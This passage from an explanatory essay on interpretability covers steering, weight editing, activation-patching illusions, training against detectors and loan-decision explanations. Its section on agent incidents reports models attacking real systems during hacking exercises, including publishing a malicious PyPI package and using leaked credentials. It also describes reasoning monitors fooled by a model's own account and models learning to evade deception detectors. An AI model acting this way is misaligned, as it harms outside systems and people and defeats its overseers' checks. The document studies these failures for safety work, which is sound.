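Persona vectors may be more useful during training. Fine-tuning a model on flawed data, such as answers containing mistakes, can make it more inclined to flatter or make things up in general, and Chen and colleagues found that its activations shift along the matching persona vector as this happens. An engineer can subtract the vector from the finished model, with the side effects described above. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the vector during training. The added vector supplies the shift that the model would otherwise have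 learned from the data, so training builds less of that shift into the weights. Once training ends, the engineer stops adding the vector, and the model flatters less than it otherwise would have. The same vectors can also help the engineer find and remove the training examples responsible.

### When to use a prompt or fine-tuning instead

A prompt is usually the better edit if the engineer controls it and users have no reason to try to override it. It takes minutes to write, does the least damage to other abilities, and lets anyone read what it is supposed to do. In Bao and colleagues' tests, it also got the highest steering scores on the arithmetic prompts of about 1,000 tokens. An engineer who needs a stronger effect can add steering to the prompt. When Heyman and Vandeputte did this for formatting instructions, such as writing in a given number of sections, the share of instructions Gemma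 2 9B followed rose from 85.7% to 93.1%, and the text did not become noticeably less coherent.

Fine-tuning is better when the engineer has good examples of the desired behaviour and wants the change to be permanent, for instance because other people will run the model with their own prompts. Ikram and colleagues' results suggest restricting fine-tuning to a well-chosen layer or to harmless directions, since ordinary fine-tuning damaged arithmetic nearly as much as AlphaEdit did. Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training, so the engineer should test refusals as well as the target behaviour.

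This leaves a smaller role for direct edits. Steering is useful when users will try to override a prompt, or when no prompt can produce the change. The Sonnet 4.5 auditors faced the second case, since asking the model to stop noticing that it was in a test would hardly have worked. Weight edits suit an engineer who has a list of facts to correct and can check each one in realistic conversations afterwards.

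The engineer at the lender should probably start by deleting applicants' names before the model sees them, which is simpler than any of these methods. If race still affects decisions through postcodes or the wording of a letter, the next step is to fine-tune the model on pairs of applications that differ only in those details and have the same correct decision. Subtracting a race-related vector would come later, if at all, because tests so far give little reason to expect the model to judge credit as well afterwards.

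## When success at one aim is evidence for another

Suppose the lender's engineer subtracts a race-related vector from the model's activations, and the gap in approvals between two groups of test applicants closes. This doesn't show that the vector was how the model used race, because subtracting it might only counteract a bias that arises elsewhere in the network. It also doesn't show that the model is now fair, because applicants unlike those in the test might still face that bias. Success at understanding, changing or checking a model is often weak evidence about the other two.

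### From locating a fact to editing it

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, which adds noise to a prompt and then restores the model's original activations one at a time. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. For several hundred facts, it measured how much restoring each layer helped the model recover the correct answer, then how well editing the same facts worked at different layers.

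The two measurements were almost unrelated. At any given layer, edits worked about as well for facts with a weak tracing effect as for facts with a strong one. Some layers were better to edit than others, but the better layers were much the same for every fact. The choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success about as well as the layer and the tracing results together. This was true of ROME, its successor MEMIT and fine-tuning.

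Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing identifies where restoring an activation recovers an answer, while editing requires a place where new weights can override that answer. These places can differ because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Suppose layer 6 adds 5 points to the score for "Seattle" and no other layer contributes. Tracing would correctly identify layer 6, but an edit to layer 12 that adds 8 points to "Paris" would still change the answer.

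Tracing results predicted editing success better when the edit resembled the tracing. In one variation, the edited model had to give the correct answer even though noise had corrupted the prompt. Tracing results then predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

These results are from 2023, but newer editing methods give little reason to revise the conclusion. CrispEdit, for example, does well without locating facts.

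An engineer who uses tracing to choose where to edit a fact needs to check whether the same edit, with the same amount of tuning, works better at the traced location than at other layers and at randomly chosen locations. If it doesn't, the tracing may still correctly describe how the model recalls the fact, but it hasn't helped to change it.

### From a successful edit to an explanation

Many researchers have reasoned in the opposite direction. They identify a component that seems to represent a concept, change it, and take it as confirmation if the model's behaviour changes as expected. Hase and colleagues accept this as a reasonable step, but say it doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, that the same change requires editing that component, or that no other component would be better to edit.

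*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example in which a successful edit looks like strong evidence for a location that is wrong. It searches for the best possible edit at each location, since a poor edit can fail even at the right one. Edits found this way at randomly chosen locations could make a model behave as well as training the whole model did. If an edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success at one location is little evidence that the location is right.

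The problem is worse for directions, because a layer with thousands of numbers offers an enormous choice of them. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a direction can control a model's output without being the one the model uses. Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as

output = 2 × second number + third number

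The network therefore just returns x, through the third number. The first number changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second number is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but no input changes it.

Researchers test a direction by activation patching, which copies part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose they copy it from a run on input 3 into a run on input 1. If the copied part carries the input's value, the output should change from 1 to 3.

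| What the researcher copies | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The third number, which the network uses | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The part along a diagonal between the first two numbers | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The diagonal passes the test perfectly. The first number differs between the two runs, so copying along the diagonal transfers half of that difference into the second number, which activates the dormant part. But the second number is always 0 when the network runs on its own, so the network never produces the state (2, 1, 1) without intervention. The diagonal would work well for changing the output, but it is a false explanation of how the network calculates it.

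Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model that had to choose which of two names completed a sentence. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching everything the layer had computed raised the preference slightly. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. They can be for an engineer who only wants to change the answer, but someone who wants to know how the model ordinarily chooses a name needs evidence about states that occur in ordinary use.

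### How training inflates a direction's effect

A direction can mislead researchers even if it isn't dormant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from a puzzle in published results, where copying one direction of a model's state often changes the output more than copying the whole state, which contains that direction. Researchers had tended to read the larger effect as a sign that the direction isolated the concept more cleanly.

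Most of these directions come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying the part of the state along it from another input makes the model give that input's answer. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare everything else with this whole-state copy.

Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let w measure how strongly the output responds to each number in the state. For a direction d with a length of one, the effect of patching is approximately

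effect of d = (w · d) × (d · Δ)

The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, w · Δ. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-number example, Δ = (1, 0), so the input changes only the first number, and w = (1, 1), so the output responds equally to both. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does copying only along the direction (1, 0). Copying along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and copying along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it also moves the second number by 0.354, which the input never does. If the output responded only to the second number, copying the whole state would do nothing,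 but copying along the direction halfway between Δ and the new w would still have an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe.

Training that rewards larger effects will find directions like the halfway one. If all the inputs share one direction w, the largest effect a single direction can have is

½ × (1 + 1 / cos θ) times the effect of the whole state

where θ is the angle between w and the average Δ. In the last state before the output, the median angle was 79.7°, at which the largest possible effect is about 3.3 times that of the whole state.

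Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. In the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, which gives a true effect to compare with DAS. The directions DAS found with its usual training had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and their median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the true effect, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training goal, from making the other answer as likely as possible to matching the true effect. Training from the same starting points now produced directions whose effects were a median of 3% away from the true effect, so the excess came mostly from the original goal.

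The same thing happened inside six small models, where DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In a film review containing "I cherished it", copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the model's verdict by 9% of the full effect, while copying only the DAS direction moved it by 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz prevented the patch from changing the model's attention, the effect of the DAS direction also fell to 9%. The direction had worked mostly by making the last word attend more to the verb, which doesn't happen when the verb itself is changed. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these misleading effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full effect.

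This affects how researchers rank methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark for locating grammatical concepts, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state copying. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps for six models and found that the lead was an excess of this kind, not evidence that DAS had found better locations for the concepts.

But the size of an effect doesn't prove whether a direction is right or wrong. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the false diagonal has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing sizes would not expose it. In the name task, a direction that they had validated reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The mathematics is also approximate, and works less well inside a network than at the end. At 4,894 places, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum.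 The full maps cover only small models, though three maps for each of four larger models looked similar.

A researcher who uses an edit as evidence for an explanation should therefore report the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Repeating the test with attention held fixed, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, also helps because it shows one way the direction may be creating an effect of its own. The researcher then needs evidence that ordinary inputs move the activations along this direction about as far as the edit does, and that preventing this movement changes ordinary answers. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, changing the name moved the activations, on average, only a fortieth as far as the steering that reversed nearly every approval.

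### From reading a concept to steering with it

A direction that detects a concept well can still be a poor way to control it. The AxBench benchmark tested methods on both detecting concepts in text and steering a model's output. The difference of averages was among the best methods at detection, but its steering scores were a fraction of those for a plain prompt. SAE features were not competitive with the best methods at either task.

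In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argued that intervention should be a standard test for interpretability methods, because researchers usually designed methods for either understanding or control and seldom tested them for both. They measured how often an intervention produced the intended change and how much coherence the text lost. For simple, concrete concepts, probes and SAEs did worse than lenses, which translate an activation into the words it would lead the model to produce. One likely reason is that a lens is tied to the model's output from the start, while a probe only has to separate two sets of examples. Intervening on a model's internals often made the text less coherent, and prompting worked better. Some steering vectors have since beaten prompts, but they were trained for control, so their success doesn't show that a good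 detector will steer well.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's geometry helps explain the gap. A detector uses the average Δ, the direction in which activations differ when a concept is present. Steering depends on w, the direction to which the output responds. The angle between the two is 79.7°, so a push along the average Δ has only about 18% of the effect of an equally long push along w (cos 79.7° ≈ 0.18). A stronger push can compensate, but it also moves the activation further in directions unrelated to the intended change. The angle comes from the last state before the output and may differ in the middle layers, where engineers usually steer.

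In an extreme case, a concept can be easy to read from a model without affecting its output. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2026 experiment by Konrad and colleagues on a pretrained model's moral judgements. A simple probe could detect how a question was morally framed, but the direction it found was almost perpendicular to the one that determined the model's verdicts, and the framing had no measurable effect on them. An auditor who found this direction might wrongly report that the framing influenced the model, and an engineer might waste time trying to remove it.

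Detection can help with steering, as Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelled SAE features showed. Good detection can narrow down the candidates, but the engineer still has to steer with each one at several strengths, measure how strongly the concept appears and how much the text degrades, and compare the result with that of prompting. A vector that steers towards a concept also has to be tested separately as a detector, because activations may hardly vary along its direction when the concept appears naturally.

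### Explaining what an agent did

After a model does something dangerous, investigators try to explain the action, while others want to know what it implies about the model. Anthropic's investigations of its models' attacks on real systems during hacking exercises show that these can be very different questions.

When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had often called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed. If so, the main remedy was to configure the exercises properly. In September, Anthropic revised its explanation and said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

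In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It succeeded after more than a thousand actions. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

The investigators first tested whether the model could have recognised that the internet was real. They showed separate copies of the model each result it had received from its tools, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly done so in only about 1% of cases.

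They then went back to a point just before the model committed to its plan, edited the transcript and ran the model again. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns regardless of these signs, so a mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation.

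One edit, a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, stopped the original attack completely, but the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

These experiments use the same logic as rerunning a loan application with a different income. Reading the model's activations added less. Anthropic applied its natural language autoencoder to 234 actions for which the model had called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of them, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Other descriptions referred to the model "building a justification for continuing", which might reveal a hidden motive or just paraphrase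 the model's open argument for continuing. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own.

The explanations did show that similar actions had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better information about authorisation would probably have prevented many of its attacks. Mythos 5, however, often continued regardless of the evidence.

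In a third case, an internal research model broke into several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the investigators reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript could easily have given false reassurance that the model stops once it realises its targets are real. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, so the real name had an effect, but not a reliable one. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer.

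### From one incident to the whole model

An explanation of one incident gives investigators a hypothesis to test in other situations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took this approach in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), after Mythos 5 attacked the real maintainer of an open-source project during one of the institute's exercises. They worked closely with Anthropic, which published its own assessment the same day, so the two investigations are not fully independent evidence.

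On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task without being asked, it continued the attack in every sample. Even when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. An auditor who had only interviewed the model would have wrongly expected it to stop.

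To find out whether this was an isolated case, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and gave them to eight models. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the models' reasoning to see why they sometimes held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
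| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The rates measure only behaviour, but how reassuring a low rate is depends on the model's reasons for not attacking. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, yet GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail. It might attack more often if attacking were easier or if it were more capable. The researchers took these reasons from the models' own written reasoning and had no independent way to check them.

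Like Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, the newer Claude models' low rates are hard to interpret because these models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate may instead overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, the rates were 60% for Mythos 5, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two tests used different situations and counted different actions, so none of these figures is a model's general rate of misbehaviour.

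No explanation or audit gave advance warning of the incidents. Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed misalignment this severe. AISI's security staff discovered the institute's own incident after noticing unusual data transfers, according to its *Incident Report*. The investigations did improve later tests. Anthropic's tests now include a misconfigured exercise that cannot be solved within its permitted scope, a situation the company had never tried before.

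Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted. These monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because they treated the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. A monitor that relies on a model's explanation of its own actions can therefore approve an attack that would have looked alarming from the actions alone.

To judge a whole model from one explained incident, investigators would need to show that the same cause operates in many situations, including ones very unlike the original. They would also need to measure how often it leads to harm in runs that the model doesn't recognise as tests. AISI's exercises vary the situation only within cybersecurity, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that their results extend further. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.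 That is plausible, but explaining what happened in a hacking exercise can't establish it.

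## When pursuing one aim damages another

Work on one aim can also damage another. Suppose a lender's developers keep training a model until a bias detector stops flagging it. The supervisor can no longer use that detector to check whether the bias is gone, because training would have continued until it found nothing, even if the bias remained. Similar conflicts arise when an edit removes a warning sign that auditors relied on, when someone who needed a full explanation gets a short one, and when applicants learn exactly what a model measures.

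### Training against a detector

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are deceptive, and a detector flags 18 of those 20 and none of the honest ones. If the developers discard the flagged models, 82 remain, two of them deceptive, so the share of deceptive models falls from 20% to 2.4%. Running the detector on the 82 again would reveal nothing new, since all of them have already passed. An auditor who treated the second clean result as new evidence would estimate the risk at about 0.25%, a tenth of the true figure.

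Developers rarely throw away an expensive model, so suppose instead that they keep training the 18 flagged models until they pass. Training rewards anything that lowers the detector's score, whether the model becomes honest or deceives people in ways the detector misses. If nine become honest and nine learn to evade the detector, all 100 models now pass, but 11 are deceptive, including two that were never flagged.

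In experiments, training with deception detectors has made models honest under some conditions and led them to evade the detectors under others (Cundy and Gleave, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, 2025; *The Obfuscation Atlas*, 2026).

Amodei therefore wants developers to treat interpretability like a test set, the examples they keep out of training to measure what a model has learned. On this view, they should be very hesitant to train production models directly on interpretability results. Consulting the results too often also makes them less reliable, though more slowly. For example, when auditors traced a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to badly translated training data, the obvious response would have been to fix the data. But after 50 rounds of auditing and fixing, a clean audit would be weaker evidence of a sound model than a clean first audit, because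 the developers would have kept making changes until the audit found nothing.

In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stated a stricter rule: developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the techniques for analysing that method. He calls breaking this rule "the Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the rule.

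### The case for using interpretability in training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that the rule against training on activations is premature. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations. Some goals may be much easier to specify with activations, such as making a model behave well for the right reasons and not just because it knows someone is watching. Nanda also questions how much of a test set the rule protects, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough.

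The most detailed success so far concerns hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B to correct itself, using probes in place of an expensive fact-checker:

1. The model writes a long answer. One probe finds the factual claims in it, and a second estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. For each suspect claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote.
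3. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the model learns by reinforcement to produce ones that score well.

During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model can therefore raise its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. In principle, it could still learn to write text that fools the probes.

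The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but the trained model alone contributed only 10 points of this. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed another 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about 31%. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become more cautious. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using a large model with web search would have cost about $344,000.

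After training, the scoring probes chose between corrections equally well using the new model's activations or the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, but hallucination is an easier case than deception, because a model gains nothing in this training by making things up, while a deceptive answer may earn a better score on the task itself. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer or stronger training might eventually lead the model to evade the probes. The probes that detect suspect claims also caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations when it ran with inserted corrections, so they would be a poor way to verify that it doesn't hallucinate.

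Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, checked more directly whether detectors still work after training. They trained versions of Gemma 3 1B to prefer less toxic responses to rude comments, using either an ordinary text classifier or one or more probes to identify the less toxic responses. They then tested the trained models with probes they had not used in training and with new probes trained on the models' changed activations.

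| What judged the responses | Toxic responses after training | AUROC of probes kept out of training | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The untrained model gave toxic responses 23% of the time. Surprisingly, probes worked worst on the model whose training had not involved probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on preferences set by a probe favours keeping the relevant information readable. Each figure comes from a single run of a small model, and the toxicity rates from only 100 prompts, so the differences could easily be noise. Toxicity is also visible to readers in the text, while a lie might not be.

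Developers can also examine the training data before the model learns from it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to compare the responses that a dataset marks as preferred with those it marks as rejected. This produces a list of concepts, and a developer can decide which ones the model should not learn. The comparison showed, for example, that training on Dolci, a popular public dataset, made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

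The developer can then filter out the examples responsible, or add a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training, so that the model attributes the trait to the prompt and drops it when the prompt is gone. Steering towards the trait during training works in a similar way, as with persona vectors. The most direct option is to change the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

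where λ sets the strength of the correction. To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness in 5% of the training data. All four methods reduced the traits substantially in most cases, though filtering was less reliable for traits that showed throughout a response.

Changing the reward puts more optimization pressure on detectors than filtering does, because it directly trains the model to lower the concept's score by whatever means. Filtering only removes examples and never rewards the model for appearing clean. Where filtering works, it is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to keep SAE features usable for later audits.

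### Keeping some detectors out of training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, has a stake in the question because it wants to use interpretability to control what models learn. It suggests using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, throughout training, and slower, more thorough ones for a test before release, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate at length.

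In the example with 100 models, 11 deceptive ones passed the first detector. A second detector that catches 90% of deception and relies on entirely different signals would flag about 10 of them, but one that relies on the same signals as the first would probably flag none. Goodfire acknowledges this limit, since the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information. It also says that any scheme of this kind would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model.

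The proposal's weakness is that activation oracles and the other testing tools are still unreliable. Nanda takes the lack of reliable detectors as a reason to experiment now, while there is little to lose. Commenters on Nanda's post drew the opposite lesson, arguing that developers can't tell whether training has removed bad behaviour or hidden it unless they have a detector they know still works. One commenter expects companies to assume the best unless someone proves otherwise.

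Both positions are reasonable because they mostly concern different models. An experiment on a small research model puts nobody at risk and is the only way to learn how easily detectors break. For a model that a company will release, Amodei's caution seems right until those experiments give clearer answers. If developers do train with a detector, Nanda would worry more about repeatedly retraining the detector as the model trains, since that might make the model hard to probe at all. If the detector stays fixed, researchers may be able to train a new one afterwards.

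Before training starts, developers should also choose which detectors to hold back and give them to a separate team. They should record every time the detectors' results influence training. After training, the team needs to check those detectors on new examples of known deception, because a clean result means little if the detector has stopped working.

### Edits that hide a symptom

An edit can cause the same loss of evidence even if no one trains against a detector. In the earlier example, an edit to layer 12 made the model output "Paris" as the Space Needle's location by adding 8 points to that answer. The edit suppressed the original fact but didn't remove it, since layer 6 still added 5 points to "Seattle". If later training weakened the edit to 4 points, the model would output "Seattle" again.

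This matters more when the aim is unlearning, making a model lose dangerous or private knowledge. Researchers who test unlearned models have often found that the models kept much of the knowledge and had mostly stopped expressing it. Barez and colleagues warn that methods such as PISCES, which edits a concept out of the weights, may leave abilities that some prompts can still bring out, with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

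An edit can also remove the signal an auditor relies on. Suppose two numbers in a lending model's activations differ by race, averaging (2, 1) for one group of applicants and (0, 0) for another. An auditor's probe uses only the first number. If an engineer sets that number to 1 for everyone, the probe can do no better than chance, and the auditor may report that the information about race is gone. But the second number still differs by race, and later layers may still use it. A new probe trained on the edited model would detect the difference.

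Further training can undo this kind of edit. Goodfire gives the example of training text that solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. A developer who wants the model to learn only the arithmetic might remove the "pirate" direction from each training update. This eventually fails, because the data still reward talking like a pirate and the model learns another way to represent it.

The same can happen with behaviour that an auditor reads directly, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's remarks that it seemed to be in a test. A developer could train a model not to write such remarks, but the model might still recognise tests silently, as Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done on some evaluations. Auditors would then lose their most convenient evidence of test recognition, and the test scores would be no more trustworthy.

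Suppression is often enough, which is the best argument for it. If a customer service model uses a rude phrase, the company only needs it to stop using the phrase. Trying to remove every trace of an idea could damage related knowledge enough to outweigh the benefit. Suppression is not enough when other people can retrain the model, or when the hidden cause also affects other outputs. For example, a lending model can stop mentioning an applicant's neighbourhood and still be less likely to approve them because of it.

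An engineer should therefore say whether the edit has suppressed the behaviour or removed it. "The model no longer gives this answer in these 500 conversations" is a claim about suppression. A claim of removal needs other kinds of evidence, including signs that the engineer did not use when designing the edit. The engineer must also look for this evidence after the edit. Barez and colleagues imagine a report that declares a deceptive circuit completely removed, although a backup route has emerged since the removal.

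### Audits and explanations that an edit makes out of date

Audits and explanations describe one version of a model, so they may no longer hold after an edit. In the two-factor loan model, the refused applicant would have got the loan without the late payments, because low income alone gave a risk of 0.20 and the limit was 0.25. Suppose an engineer edits the model to correct its treatment of another group, which raises the risk for low income alone to 0.27. The explanation is still correct for the original refusal, but it would mislead the applicant in a new application, because low income alone now puts the risk above the limit.

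The lender therefore needs both versions. It must use the old one to explain a past decision, because the law requires the reasons that actually applied. It needs the new one to advise someone who wants to reapply. If it deletes the old weights, it may be unable to answer a complaint.

An edit can also make interpretability tools less accurate. A probe's threshold and an SAE's labels are based on the old model's activations, and an edit may change what those activations mean. Wehner and Fritz saw probe accuracy fall even after training that involved no probes. Goodfire lists the problem of tools becoming outdated as a model learns among the main unsolved ones. If a probe raises fewer alarms after an edit, this could be because the model improved or because the probe became less accurate.

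A company may be unable to repeat a full audit after every small change, but it can rerun the parts that take less work, such as comparing the old and new versions' outputs on the same inputs and testing each probe on fresh examples with known answers. If the outputs have changed in unexpected places or a probe has lost accuracy, the company should repeat the rest of the audit before relying on the old conclusions. An edit to the audited behaviour should always trigger a new audit. Steering makes comparison easier because an engineer can switch it off, but the auditor still has to examine the model with the steering that customers will get.

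### Short explanations and false confidence

Leaving things out makes an explanation easier to read but can mislead someone who uses it to judge the whole model. Suppose a lender rejects applicants whose predicted risk is above 0.25, and its model adds 0.02 to the risk of everyone in certain neighbourhoods. Each applicant gets a notice listing the four factors that added most to their risk, and neighbourhood is never one of them. Of 10,000 applicants from those neighbourhoods, 300 have risks above 0.25 but no higher than 0.27, so they would have got a loan if they had lived elsewhere. Every notice is accurate, but an auditor who read all 10,000 would find no mention of neighbourhood and might conclude that the model ignored it.

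A convincing explanation can also make people trust an output that is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI's recommendations on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission test questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendations, whether or not they were correct, and did not improve how well the person and AI performed together. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani found that people familiar with bail decisions were more willing to trust a model that used race and gender when its explanation showed only acceptable factors correlated with them.

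Overall accuracy can hide this effect. In an invented example, a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of which are right, and makes the opposite decision whenever they reject one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 83 |

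The officer makes one more correct decision with explanations than without, so explanations would improve the result on a test of overall accuracy. But the officer also accepts 50% more wrong recommendations. If human review is meant to catch the model's mistakes, the explanations have made the review worse.

None of this justifies giving applicants pages of calculations. Orgad and colleagues point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a list of important pixels would not help. Even developers get little from a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact". A short explanation answers a narrow question well, and it causes trouble mainly when people use it to answer a broader one.

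The lender can keep a full record of each decision, including the inputs, the model version, every factor's measured effect and the test runs that support the stated reasons. The applicant would get a notice summarising that record, while the auditor would get the full record and access to the model. The lender should state in the notice that it lists only the main factors. The lender should also test explanations on cases where the model is wrong, and count how many mistakes the loan officer catches with and without them.

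### Reasons that applicants can exploit

More precise reasons for a decision are easier to contest but also easier to exploit. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least £2,000 in the bank on the day they apply. Among 200 applicants, 100 meet the requirement because they save regularly, and 5% of them would default. The other 100 don't meet it, and 15% would default. The lender then publishes the rule, and 50 people in the second group borrow £2,000 from relatives for a day to qualify.

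The lender now approves 150 people. It should expect 5 defaults among the savers and 7.5 among the others, so the default rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. The borrowed money changed the balance the lender measured, but not anyone's ability to repay. If the lender responds by raising the requirement to £4,000, some genuine savers will be refused loans because of what the others did.

An applicant who instead saves £170 a month for a year may also reach £2,000, but probably becomes a safer borrower. Helping people do this is one purpose of giving reasons. A change that leaves the risk the same can also be legitimate. An applicant might correct a balance the lender had wrong, or rewrite a casual letter in a formal tone because the model scores formal letters higher. Rewriting the letter deceives nobody, and tone was a poor reason to refuse a loan. Passing off a one-day loan as savings is different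 because it misleads the lender about something it has good reason to ask about.

Some cases fall in between, such as when a person pays off a credit card the week before applying for a loan instead of the week after. The debt is lower on the day the lender checks, though the person's habits are the same. It seems fair to allow this, since the applicant has told the truth and the lender chose to look at a single day.

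Counterfactuals can also expose trade secrets, since many of them together can reveal a lot about a model even if each reveals little. If a lender uses a linear formula with 20 inputs, 20 suitable counterfactuals that fall exactly on the approval limit are enough to work out where the limit lies for every applicant. A rival could collect them from refused customers. A complex model would take many more, and rounding the figures would make the limit harder to work out.

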